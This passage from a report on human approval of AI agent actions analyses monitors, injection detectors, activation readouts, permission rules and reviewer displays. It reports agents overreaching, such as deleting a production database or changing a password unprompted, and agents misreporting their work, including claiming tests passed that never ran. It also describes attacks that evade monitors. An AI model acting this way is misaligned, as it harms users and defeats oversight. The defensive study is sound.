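A consequence rule considers only what the action would do. GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, lets read-only tool calls run and asks the user to approve the rest. *SafeFlow* (2026) uses a more detailed list that singles out sending data outside, running code, running privileged commands and destructive writes, and it separately marks access to credentials and sensitive data. An operator might add payments above a certain amount.

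The rule applies whatever the cause of an action, so it also covers the agent's own mistakes. Wang and colleagues describe how Replit's coding agent deleted a production database in July 2025, which they attribute to overly broad permissions. If no outside text is involved in such a case, exposure and provenance give no warning, but any list of destructive actions would include deleting a database.

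Costa and colleagues found a subtler case in AgentDojo, in which a user asks the agent to change a password if it finds a suspicious transaction. The agent looked at amounts and dates, decided that a large payment was suspicious without reading its description, and changed the password. Because the agent had read only trusted data, the change passed every provenance check. A rule that sends credential changes to a person would have halted it.

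It is hard to decide which actions are consequential, because a click in a browser may open a menu or buy a ticket. Kolluri and colleagues treated clicking, typing and opening an address as consequential on WASP, and hovering and scrolling as harmless. Although the tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, the agent needed between 1 and 3.7 approvals per task, depending on the model and the site. Reading a web page can also send data out, because an agent can write private details into a web address and then open it. That is presumably why Meta's example travel assistant does not visit addresses it has composed itself.

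A signal based on an action's consequences also misses harmful actions that look routine, such as copying the invoice rows into a file. It would flag the email to the auditor, but an operator tired of approval requests may well add the auditor to a list of approved recipients.

### Mismatch with the request

Access to a tool does not authorize an agent to use it for every purpose. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that credentials may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to take. A mismatch check compares the agent's proposed action with the user's request, usually by having a second language model judge whether the action serves the request. The check is meant to detect overreach directly, whatever the cause.

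Wang and colleagues explain that this judgment is difficult because a request may not make clear which actions are permitted. "Fix this bug" leaves nearly all of them unspecified, and "Read the file and follow its instructions" appears to authorize whatever an attacker has put in the file. Some of the missing information is known only to the user, so even a more capable model could not find it in the request. Text that misleads the agent may also mislead the second model, which leaves the check itself open to attack. Wang and colleagues found no production system among their 21 that based its checks on the user's request in this way.

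The invoice request is an easier case because "only the summary totals" is an explicit restriction. A check that opens report.csv will find individual rows and can report the conflict, but one that is given only the tool, the recipient and the file name cannot. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) proves more generally that if everything a monitor reads is the same whether or not an action is authorized, the monitor must flag both cases equally often.

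Their experiments also come close to giving an error rate for mismatch checks. They used pairs of agent tasks that differed in one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determined whether an action was authorized. The harmful actions came from the agents' own overreach, not from planted text. A language model that read the agent's history and reasoning just before the action ranked unauthorized actions above legitimate ones about 94% of the time. Under the simple bell-curve model, that corresponds to a d′ of about 2.2. But the text contained the deciding fact, which it often doesn't when a request is vague. Each check also took about 33 seconds, longer than the agent's own turn, so checking every action would be slow.

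### Detectors that scan incoming text

An injection detector scores incoming text for signs of planted instructions. Some detectors compare the text with known attacks, and others check whether the agent's task changes after it reads the text. A detector needs no labels and can raise an alarm before the agent acts. It may also catch text that a check on tool calls would miss because the text only corrupts the agent's answer, for example by inflating a fare.

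The error rates are hard to estimate because a measured catch rate applies only to the attacks in the test, and attackers can rewrite a message until it passes. The measured rate is therefore a best case. Kolluri and colleagues class existing detectors as heuristic and cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, in which attacks got past a combination of two training-based defenses 100% of the time and past 12 other defenses with similar ease.

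In Anthropic's more recent browser test of Opus 5, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios with the strongest safeguards on. But the test measured the combined effect of the safeguards and the model's own resistance, and its result is still consistent with a true attack success rate of about 2%.

When attacks are rare, most of the alarms from even a good detector can be false. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an agent reads 10,000 outside texts, 10 of which contain planted instructions. A detector that catches 90% of those 10 and flags 1% of the clean texts would raise about 109 alarms, of which 9, or about one in twelve, would be real.

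Even a correct alarm may not require a person's decision, because the detector judges the text, and the agent may ignore the malicious instructions in it. About 97% of the attempts in the red-teaming competition failed. After an alarm, tightening the rules for the rest of the session usually makes more sense than interrupting someone immediately.

### Readings of the model's internal state

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A *readout* is a weighted sum of these numbers that researchers train to separate two kinds of case. Fayyazi and colleagues took readouts from four openly available models after the agent had finished reasoning about a step but before it wrote the tool call.

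They trained the readout on their paired tasks, in which agents overreached without any planted text. The examples included the same action with and without authorization, so the readout could not succeed just by recognizing risky types of action. They set the threshold to flag 10% of authorized actions. On new tasks of the same kind, the readout flagged 84–98% of violations, depending on the model, and 7–14% of authorized critical actions.

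The result did not carry over to planted text. Fayyazi and colleagues ran the readout on AgentDojo, with attacks signed in the user's name and the false alarm rate again at 10%. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, it flagged 7% of the calls that an attack had caused, and 12% when the model was warned not to obey instructions in tool results. In Google's Gemma-4, with the same warning, it flagged 9%. All three rates are close to the 10% expected from a random alarm and correspond to a d′ between about −0.2 and 0.1.

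Fayyazi and colleagues conclude that the readout detects whether the agent believes an action is unauthorized. An agent that knowingly overreaches has read the fact that forbids the action, but one that mistakes planted text for its user's request doesn't believe the action is unauthorized. The model gpt-oss gave a reason for doubt before only 2% of the calls it made because of this mistake. In another experiment that supports this explanation, the readout did not reduce violations by agents that broke an airline's rules without checking them.

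The researchers then trained the same type of readout on tool calls from 29 AgentDojo tasks. Injections had caused some of these calls. Others came from agents that had seen planted text and ignored it, so the readout had to detect obedience, not just exposure. At a 10% false alarm rate, it now flagged 88% of injected calls in Gemma-4 and 89% in gpt-oss, a d′ of about 2.5. It also did well on attackers' goals left out of its training.

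On 68 further tasks, the software responded to each alarm by altering the model's activations and having it write the step again. Successful attacks fell from 11.7% to 5.7% for Gemma-4 and from 28.5% to 17.5% for gpt-oss. The reduction is smaller than one might expect from the 88–89%, partly because the intervention did not always change the action. No person took part, so the test does not show whether someone reviewing the flagged calls would have stopped more or fewer of them.

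The readout takes very little extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. But it requires access to the model's internals, which customers of a closed model don't have. The attacks in training and testing shared one style, and Fayyazi and colleagues did not test attackers who try to evade the readout. They report that once the agent had written out its plan, text monitors did about as well as the readout on knowing violations, so the readout's main advantage there is that it uses less compute.

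### A rule that combines them

The approval counts in the table come from Kolluri and colleagues' attack-free runs with o3-mini.

| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | How often it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Any action after planted text arrives | The agent's own mistakes; attacks carried over in memory | On nearly every action of an agent that reads email or the web; 32.4 approvals if limited to consequential actions |
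| Provenance | Actions that untrusted text may have steered; data sent to the wrong readers | False content in a permitted message; mistakes based on trusted data | 18.8 approvals with FIDES |
| Consequence | Serious actions, whatever their cause | Harm in routine steps or through approved channels | 48.2 approvals |
| Mismatch | Overreach that an explicit request rules out | Whatever a vague request leaves open | Depends on how precise the request is |
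| Detector | Planted text that resembles known attacks | Text rewritten to evade it | Depends on the threshold |
| Internal readout | Attacks like those in its training | Attacks unlike them, if the agent takes the action to be authorized | On 10% of legitimate calls at the threshold tested |

Joining signals with "or" catches more harm and raises more false alarms, while joining them with "and" reduces both. If two independent signals each catch 90% of harmful actions and flag 10% of legitimate ones, asking a person when either fires catches 99% of harmful actions and flags 19% of legitimate ones. Asking only when both fire catches 81% and flags 1%. Real signals are not independent, because a passage that misleads the agent may also mislead the model that checks it, so the gain from combining them will be smaller.

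*SafeFlow* combines several signals. It blocks an action if protected data would leave the system, if a destructive or privileged step is unnecessary for the task or has an unauthorized target, or if untrusted content reaches the part of the system that plans. A similar rule for sending actions to a person could work as follows. The software asks if the action is consequential and at least one of these conditions holds:

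- Untrusted text was in the conversation when the agent chose the action, or supplied its target, such as a recipient, an account or a command.
- The action would send data to someone outside its permitted readers, and no declassification rule covers the data.
- A mismatch check finds that the request does not call for the action, or forbids it.

A few actions, such as deleting production data, changing a password or making a large payment, should go to a person regardless of the signals, because the agent can get these wrong without any outside influence. After an alarm from a detector or a readout, copying files and opening addresses that the agent has composed also count as consequential actions for the rest of the session. A low score never cancels another signal. Similarly, in *SafeFlow*, a model's explanation can add evidence but cannot clear a label.

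Suppose that in the invoice errand, the agent opens 30 invoices one at a time, then writes a file and emails it. Suppose also that the planning model never reads outside text directly, except in the case of the harmful email, where it has opened the vendor's note. The table compares how the rules apply to the steps after the first invoice.

| Proposed action | Exposure alone | Consequence alone, auditor pre-approved | Combined rule |
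|---|---|---|---|
| Open the other 29 invoices | Ask 29 times | Allow | Allow |
| Write the file | Ask | Allow | Allow |
| Email the raw rows | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| Email the totals | Ask | Allow | Allow |

If exposure alone triggers review, the reviewer gets 31 questions in a single errand, and the harmful email comes last. If only consequence triggers it, she gets none because of the pre-approval. Without the pre-approval, she would get one question for either email, and the signal wouldn't show which email she was looking at. Under the combined rule, she gets a question only about the raw rows, and it can include the reason, which is that the auditor isn't allowed to read them.

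The combined rule is stricter than Kolluri and colleagues' policy, which lets an email through if it passes either of their two tests. It would therefore trigger questions more often than one would expect from the figure of 18.8 until the operator writes declassification rules for common cases such as the totals. It also depends on keeping outside text away from the planning model. If the planner reads every invoice itself, the first condition holds for every email it sends afterwards, so even the correct totals trigger a question. The rule also would not stop the vendor's note from changing an amount, because a false total is still a number the auditor is allowed to receive.

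## How often to ask, and who sets the rules

Under the combined rule, the agent asks one question during the invoice errand, but an agent that works all day will ask many, nearly all of them about harmless actions. It will ask fewer if it has a better filter, if it stops to ask at fewer points in a task, or if people settle some questions in advance with standing rules.

### The arithmetic of rare events

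Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, one of which is harmful. A filter that flags 0.4% of legitimate actions and catches 83% of harmful ones would raise about 41 flags, of which about 2% would be correct. A stricter filter that flags 8.5% of legitimate actions and catches 93.4% of harmful ones would raise about 850 flags, of which about 0.1% would be correct. Both pairs of rates come from Anthropic's tests of the automated reviewer in its coding agent, Claude Code, as gu-log (2026) summarizes them. The harmful actions in those tests were the agent's own overreach.

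The rate of one harmful action in 10,000 is an assumption. The real rate depends on what the agent reads, how often attackers target it and how well the model resists them. The table shows the results for different rates.

| Harmful actions | 0.4% filter: flags per 10,000 actions | Share of flags that are right | 8.5% filter: flags per 10,000 actions | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
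| 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 0.2% | 850 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 41 | 2% | 851 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 48 | 17% | 858 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 123 | 68% | 935 | 10% |

The general rule is

odds that a flag is right = odds that an action is harmful × (catch rate / false alarm rate)

The ratio in brackets is about 208 for the 0.4% filter and 11 for the 8.5% filter. Half of the 0.4% filter's flags are correct when about one action in 200 is harmful, while the 8.5% filter reaches that accuracy only when one action in 12 is harmful. The 8.5% filter shows the reviewer more harmful actions, but when one action in 10,000 is harmful, she has to answer about 7,800 more questions for each additional harmful action it flags.

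An operator can control which actions reach the filter, though not how often attackers strike. If exposure and consequence signals narrow the 10,000 actions to 500, including the harmful one, the 0.4% filter raises about three flags, and 29% of such flags are correct.

The reviewer still has to decide about each flagged action, and her best threshold depends on what share of the actions she sees are harmful. The next table is for the reviewer from the earlier example, whose sensitivity (d′) is 2.12. It is based on the assumptions that one action in 10,000 is harmful and that a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm.

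| | Questions | Reviewer's best catch rate | Harmful actions stopped overall | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 49% | 49% | 159 |
| 8.5% filter | 851 | 87% | 81% | 132 |
| 0.4% filter | 41 | 99% | 82% | 26 |

Without a filter, harmful actions are so rare that the human overseer does best by approving nearly everything, which lets half of the harmful ones through. With the 0.4% filter, 2% of what she sees is harmful, and she does best by refusing most of it. The two filters then stop about the same share of harmful actions, although one produces 20 times as many questions.

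These results are optimistic because they depend on two assumptions. The first is that the reviewer can tell harmful actions from legitimate ones as well among flagged actions as among all actions, but the legitimate actions a filter flags are the ones that look harmful. The second is that she becomes stricter when a larger share of the actions she sees are harmful. The experiment on permission rules described below gives reason to doubt that people do this.

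### Approval designs in use

Wang and colleagues found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 production systems they surveyed. The most common design requires approval for individual commands or tool calls. They note that in Claude Code, a request such as "refactor the authentication module" can lead to dozens of prompts, one for each file change, shell command and outside call.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, and presents the figure as a sign that review can become habitual. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues for fewer questions, using a simulation in which asking more often makes an agent safer at first, then less safe as the reviewer tires. The paper used 125 coding-agent actions and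 has no data from human reviewers, so operators can't use it to find where the turning point lies.

The usual remedy is to ask only about flagged actions. Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A simple version puts the agent in a *sandbox*, a closed-off environment with limited access to files and the network, and asks only when an action would cross its boundary. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that a sandbox cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Having fewer prompts is safe only if the boundary is in the right place, because the agent doesn't ask before taking harmful steps inside it, such as copying the raw invoice rows.

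Other systems estimate the risk of each action and ask for approval when it exceeds a threshold. Wang and colleagues single out RTBAS, a research system that stopped all the targeted prompt injections in its tests while reducing the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 production systems had adopted it by April 2026, although OpenAI's coding agent Codex comes close by asking when an action would leave its sandbox.

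Asking about a whole plan replaces many questions with one. Devin, a coding agent, asks for approval of its plan and again when its code is ready to merge. People seem to take plans more seriously than single actions. The website Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, and infers that developers read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. But a developer may reject a plan because she would solve the problem differently, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch bad plans. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) also points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in the details of a single call.

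Some users stop approving actions and watch the agent instead. According to gu-log's summary of Anthropic's usage data, *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), newcomers let Claude Code run without approval about 20% of the time, while users with at least 750 sessions do so more than 40% of the time. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. They evidently find watching more convenient, but the data don't show whether they stop more harmful actions.

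### When to check a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried nine agent systems and found that most did not ask whether a task was going well until they had finished it. The researchers then built a model of how often an agent should stop for a check.

The model is based on watching eight people deal with agents' mistakes in 40 trials. Most first *confirmed* whether the result was right. If it was wrong, they reviewed the agent's steps from the start to *diagnose* the first error, told the agent how to *correct* it, and waited while the agent *redid* the rest.

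Suppose a user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. If every step takes the same time, the expected time to finish the task correctly is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + V(m − 1)]

Each t is the time one of the four activities takes, and V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish from step k. The sum covers every step m from i + 1 to j. If the agent gets each step right with probability p, then P(no error) is p^(j − i) and P(first error at step m) is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). In the full model, these times and probabilities can differ between steps.

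Frequent checks make the user spend more time confirming steps. With fewer checks, when something goes wrong, the user has more steps to search through and the agent has more to redo. An algorithm works backward from the end of the task, where there is always a check, and for each step chooses the next checkpoint that gives the lowest T. In a five-step example, the agent has a 70% chance of success on each of the first two steps and 85–90% on the others. After step 1, the user checks steps 2 and 3, then waits until step 5.

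Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who supervised simulated agents as they filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant did every task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Time fell by about 29% when the agent erred early and 2% when it erred midway, but rose by 4.5% when it erred late. The experiment did not test checking every step, so it shows only that some intermediate checks are better than none.

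The mistakes were ones that real agents had made, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. No one had planted text. The model depends on this in several ways:

- It counts only the user's time, and assumes that the agent can redo whatever went wrong. An agent can't take back invoice rows that it has emailed to an outsider.
- It assumes that one error makes every later state wrong, so the next check will reveal it. An attacker can leave the rest of the task intact.
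- Once the user has verified a step, the model treats all earlier steps as correct. A user who looks at a spreadsheet of accurate totals would thereby clear an earlier step that leaked the rows.
- It takes the probability of an error from the agent's record, so checks become less frequent as the agent proves reliable. Planted text can make an agent fail at a step it has always done correctly.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions could require checks before high-stakes actions, regardless of the agent's estimated accuracy. Those checks are the essential ones for an agent that reads untrusted input. The model can add others to save the user time, but it should not remove the required ones.

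### An experiment with rules written in advance

Standing rules may reduce how often the software has to ask, since a person can make a careful decision once and the software can apply it many times. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. In a session of about 11 minutes, each person supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other seven were overreach by the assistant, with no attacker involved.

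Yan compared three arrangements:

- **Approval of every action** (34 people). The participant allowed or refused all 18.
- **Model-assisted review** (44 people). A language model had judged the actions in advance. It allowed eight and sent ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches.
- **Rules written in advance** (35 people). Participants chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran without a question.

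Asking participants to approve each action blocked 59.6% of overreach, model-assisted review blocked 53.9%, and rules the participants set themselves blocked 39.6%. After statistical adjustment, the rules blocked 20 percentage points less than approval of each action (95% confidence interval: 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 15 points less than model-assisted review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules reduced questions from 18 to about 11 per person, but they did not reliably save time because participants had to set them first.

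The rules settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. As a result, participants were asked about 199 of the 245 overreach actions in this group, and they approved 133. Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead, participants approved 90% at the moment of action.

The table shows how often participants approved each overreach when the software asked them.

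| Overreach | Approval of every action | Model-assisted review | Rules written in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
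| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

Part of the difference in the last column comes from selection. Participants who chose "never" weren't asked, so those who were asked were probably more willing to approve. But selection can't explain all of it. Across all 245 overreach actions, including those that rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% went ahead, compared with 40% when every action needed a person's approval. Yan's data can't show why people with rules approved more. Perhaps setting a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

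Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Yan counted any action beyond the assigned tasks as overreach, even if it was useful, and almost everyone was happy for the assistant to call the airport. A person who reads a proposal and agrees to it has in effect extended her request. But some participants contradicted their earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants had said whether they would want an assistant to do things of this kind. In the rules group, 56 of the questions concerned an action that the participant had said the assistant should never take, and participants approved the action in 24 of those cases.

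The results also show no sign that reviewers become stricter when more of what they see is harmful. A filter would be most useful if they did. Overreach made up 7 of the 18 questions when people were asked about every action and 7 of the 10 with model-assisted review. People approved overreach slightly more often with model-assisted review, but the difference could be due to chance. Those asked about every action had a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8 and a criterion (c) of about 0.7, meaning they could tell overreach from required actions fairly well but leaned toward approval.

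Yan worked alone, and the study is small. The participants had no money, data or reputation at stake, and an 11-minute session can't show how they would use rules over months. The seven overreaches were plainly described, whereas an attacker would try to make a harmful action look like part of the task. The four categories were also broad. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride the user needed, so participants had good reason to choose "ask".

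Recruitment is another weakness. Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, then recruited more for the rules group only. Among the 94 people recruited initially, the rules blocked 25 points less overreach than approval of every action, so the result did not depend on the later recruits. But only 16 of the 94 were in the rules group, compared with 34 and 44 in the others. If each group was equally likely, chance would produce such an uneven split about once in 600 studies. More people may have dropped out of the rules group, which had an extra step, and those who remained may have differed from those in the other groups.

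### Who should write the rules

Participants in Yan's study had to write rules before they knew which actions the rules would cover. This led to worse choices about access to private information. Both actions in that category were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any required action, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. An operator with records of an agent's past work can better judge whether such a rule would block required actions.

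The operator's rules are also more likely to work. Wang and colleagues found that end users often write rules in ordinary language, which the software merely adds to the text the agent reads. These rules depend on the agent's model following them, and planted text can override them. Developers and administrators more often write rules in a fixed format that ordinary software enforces. Yan cites a case with no attacker in which an agent began deleting messages from a safety researcher's real inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting."

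Yan built a program to give ordinary users rules that software can enforce. It sits between the agent and its tools and uses a language model to sort the tools by consequence. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools the rules covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to a person changed these figures to 11% and 7%. The test did not include tools with deliberately misleading descriptions. Yan concludes that the program is not reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own.

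Users may also be unable to tell which rules are in force, or to change them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Even with a permission set to "Needs approval", the Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, apparently because a model had inferred permission from the user's request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, users who had granted access to a folder could not revoke it within the app. Michael and Roesner also reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and found that only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

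Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a way to combine the different kinds of rule. The software first applies "deny" rules, which nothing can override, then applies "allow" rules for low-risk actions, and sends the remaining actions to a person. Huang and Zhou sort actions by how much damage a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. An operator could write the "deny" rules and let users add "allow" rules within those limits.

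"Allow" rules need the most care, because people tend to create them to stop the questions. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens what an agent may do, and only two of the 21 systems let users narrow it again. Software that learns rules from past approvals has the same problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews with software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If software learned rules from the approvals Yan's participants gave, it would let the assistant read private messages for many of them, even if they didn't want that.

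Yan suggests that the software could propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as allowing messages to a recipient she has approved several times. A rule that specifies only the recipient would still let the invoice agent send the auditor the raw rows, so a safe "allow" rule must also specify the data.

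## What to show the reviewer

An approval prompt that names only the recipient can let the raw invoice rows through, just as a standing rule can. Every detail in "Send report.csv to the auditor" is permitted. The transfer is forbidden only because of the file's history, which the prompt doesn't show.

### Local and cumulative violations

Hossain and colleagues call the invoice email a *cumulative violation*, which a person can recognize only by relating the proposed action to earlier steps. A *local violation* is visible in the proposed call itself, as when an agent is about to transfer money to a recipient the user has ruled out. Highlighting the recipient in the prompt is enough to expose the forbidden transfer, but highlighting any part of the invoice prompt would not expose the rows.

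An operator could show the reviewer a full log of the agent's actions. The log would contain the answer, but the reviewer would have to find the step where the agent selected the raw rows, connect it to the file, and connect the file to the email. In HAT-Lab, many people gave up when checking took sustained effort. Hossain and colleagues therefore designed a display, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, that makes these connections for the reviewer.

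### An experiment with four displays

They tested it on 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media. Each person used one of four displays to judge 12 proposals from an agent that handled email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. Some proposals came at the end of workflows with up to 12 steps. Six of the proposals were legitimate, and the other six were harmful and imitated the behavior of an agent misled by planted text. Twenty people used each display, for a total of 960 decisions.

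The plain prompt gave a short description of the action. The second display added the exact arguments the agent passes to the tool. The third added the user's original restriction and a chronological log of all events. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant events and included a description of their combined effect. It did not include a judgment on whether the action broke the user's restriction.

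The last two columns of the table are calculated from the pooled counts. Workload is the average score on a standard questionnaire, where a higher score means more effort.

| Display | Harmful actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision | Workload | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
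| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People with the ledger told harmful actions from legitimate ones more accurately than people with the plain prompt (sensitivity, d′, rose from 1.26 to 1.77). They also leaned less toward approval (the criterion, c, fell from 0.75 to 0.19). If they had refused only as many legitimate actions as people with the plain prompt did (8.3%), they would have caught about 65% of harmful actions at the same sensitivity. They caught 76%, but also refused 14.2% of legitimate actions. About two thirds of the 31-point improvement in the catch rate therefore came from better discrimination, and the rest from a greater readiness to refuse.

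The evidence for greater strictness is also firmer. If we treat every decision as independent, which overstates the precision, the change in c is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error), while the change in d′ is a little under twice its own.

Half the proposals in the experiment were harmful, which favored strict reviewers. If only one action in a thousand were harmful and refusal rates stayed the same, reviewers with the ledger would refuse about 190 more legitimate actions for each additional harmful one they refused. Showing them the ledger would then be worthwhile only if approving a harmful action is more than about 190 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one.

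The richer displays also take twice as long to read as the plain prompt. At 33 seconds each, the 41 questions per 10,000 actions from the 0.4% filter would take about 23 minutes, and the 851 from the 8.5% filter would take nearly eight hours. An operator who wants reviewers to read a full explanation has to send them few questions.

### Does the ledger beat a log?

Because the log and the ledger contain the same facts, comparing them isolates the effect of organizing the evidence. People approved 29 of 120 harmful actions with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After statistical adjustment, the difference was −7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −19.7 to 3.8. The ledger probably helps, but the data are also compatible with no benefit or a small disadvantage. People also decided about five seconds faster with the ledger, though the interval for that difference only just excludes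 zero.

Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis, and they do not say whether they assigned people to displays at random. The more dependable result is that evidence of any kind helped. Harmful approvals fell by 31 points, and about 22 of those points came from adding the exact arguments, the restriction and the log, before any reorganization. An operator who cannot build a ledger can still get much of the benefit by showing those three things.

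The ledger's advantage also varied by type of case. In 12-step workflows, people approved 13 of 60 harmful actions with the ledger and 20 of 60 with the log. But when the violation depended on a chain of steps, they approved 7 of 30 with either display. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed to convey such a chain, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better. The samples are too small to be conclusive.

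### The four design principles

The first principle is to quote the user's original restriction word for word. This matters most when the reviewer is not the user, or when the user gave the instruction an hour ago. If the restriction was "summary totals only", the reviewer can compare the file with those exact words.

The reviewer should see the exact tool, file and recipient, as recorded by software that the agent can't alter. Approval must not rest on the agent's description of the action, and it must apply only to the exact action that the software then executes.

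An agent's description of its work is a poor substitute for the record, even when nobody has attacked the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing reports with logs of 5,115 real sessions. The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Some omission is inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But the further an agent had departed from its original plan, the more its report resembled the plan and the less it resembled the actual work. One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had never run a test. Similarly, an agent that planned to send totals but then copied raw rows might still describe the file as totals.

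The third principle is to state the consequence. For the invoice email, the ledger shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. The reviewer no longer has to connect the steps herself, but she still has to decide whether the result breaks the restriction.

The fourth is to make every claim checkable. Each statement links to the events behind it, and the display shows where evidence is missing. This guards against errors in the ledger's own summary, which would mislead a reviewer who relied on it.

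### How the software works out the consequence

Behind the display is a *lineage tracker*, which records the sources of every file. It uses provenance, as the systems that decide when to ask a person do, but here the result is something for a person to read. When the agent writes a new file, the tracker gives it the combined history of everything that went into it:

lineage(new file) ⊇ lineage(input 1) ∪ lineage(input 2) ∪ … ∪ lineage(input k)

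The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's lineage includes at least everything on the right. The tracker keeps the whole history, even though the agent may not have copied every input, so that no sensitive source is lost from the record.

Before an action with outside consequences, a monitor predicts the effect of the action, compares it with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts:

- *Unknown*, if the record of the relevant steps is incomplete.
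- *Violation*, if the record is complete and the predicted effect breaks the policy.
- *Allowed*, in all other cases.

The monitor checks for completeness first, so it never treats an action as safe merely because it lacks the evidence against it.

Like provenance labels, lineage alone can't distinguish the raw rows from correct totals, because both files come from the same invoices. The tracker also records whether one item is a copy of another or derives from it in some other way. The prompt has to preserve that distinction, because "contains copied rows" and "contains totals calculated from the rows" lead to opposite decisions.

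### How often the monitor is right

The volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequence. In practice the monitor has to find the consequence first, so Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor separately, without reviewers. They gave it 120 points at which an agent was about to commit a violation and 120 matching points at which the proposed action was legitimate. These were scripted variants of 24 pairs of scenarios, so the cases were not fully independent.

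The monitor detected 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It wrongly flagged five legitimate actions and returned "unknown" for two others. It detected 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. If only the detected violations reached a reviewer, and she refused 76% of them, the monitor and reviewer together would stop about 68% of all violations.

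The researchers also removed parts of the monitor to find out which ones mattered. The full version detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It detected 48 without the links between files and 16 without any record of earlier steps. Without the user's restriction, it detected 30 and raised three times as many false alarms, so a generic warning about sensitive actions is a poor replacement for the user's own words. Attacks adapted to the monitor reduced the full version's detections to 60, and gaps in the record reduced them to 51.

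The monitor did better than people on these cases. Its d′ was about 3, compared with 1.77 for people with the ledger, although the two tests used different sets of cases. When the software simply blocked every violation and every unknown, two small openly available models carried out harmful actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attacked runs, down from 52 and 58. Each model also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

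If the user's restriction is clear enough for software to apply, the software should block any action that violates it without waiting for a person. Hossain and colleagues propose sending the unknown cases to people, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. When the record had gaps, blocking those cases automatically reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 77%.

A reviewer may also have to decide whether to overrule a block, which Michael and Roesner distinguish from judging compliance in the first place. The experiment with the four displays tested only how people judge compliance, because no participant saw a verdict. Seeing a verdict might help the reviewer, or she might simply follow it.

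### Long traces and false reassurance

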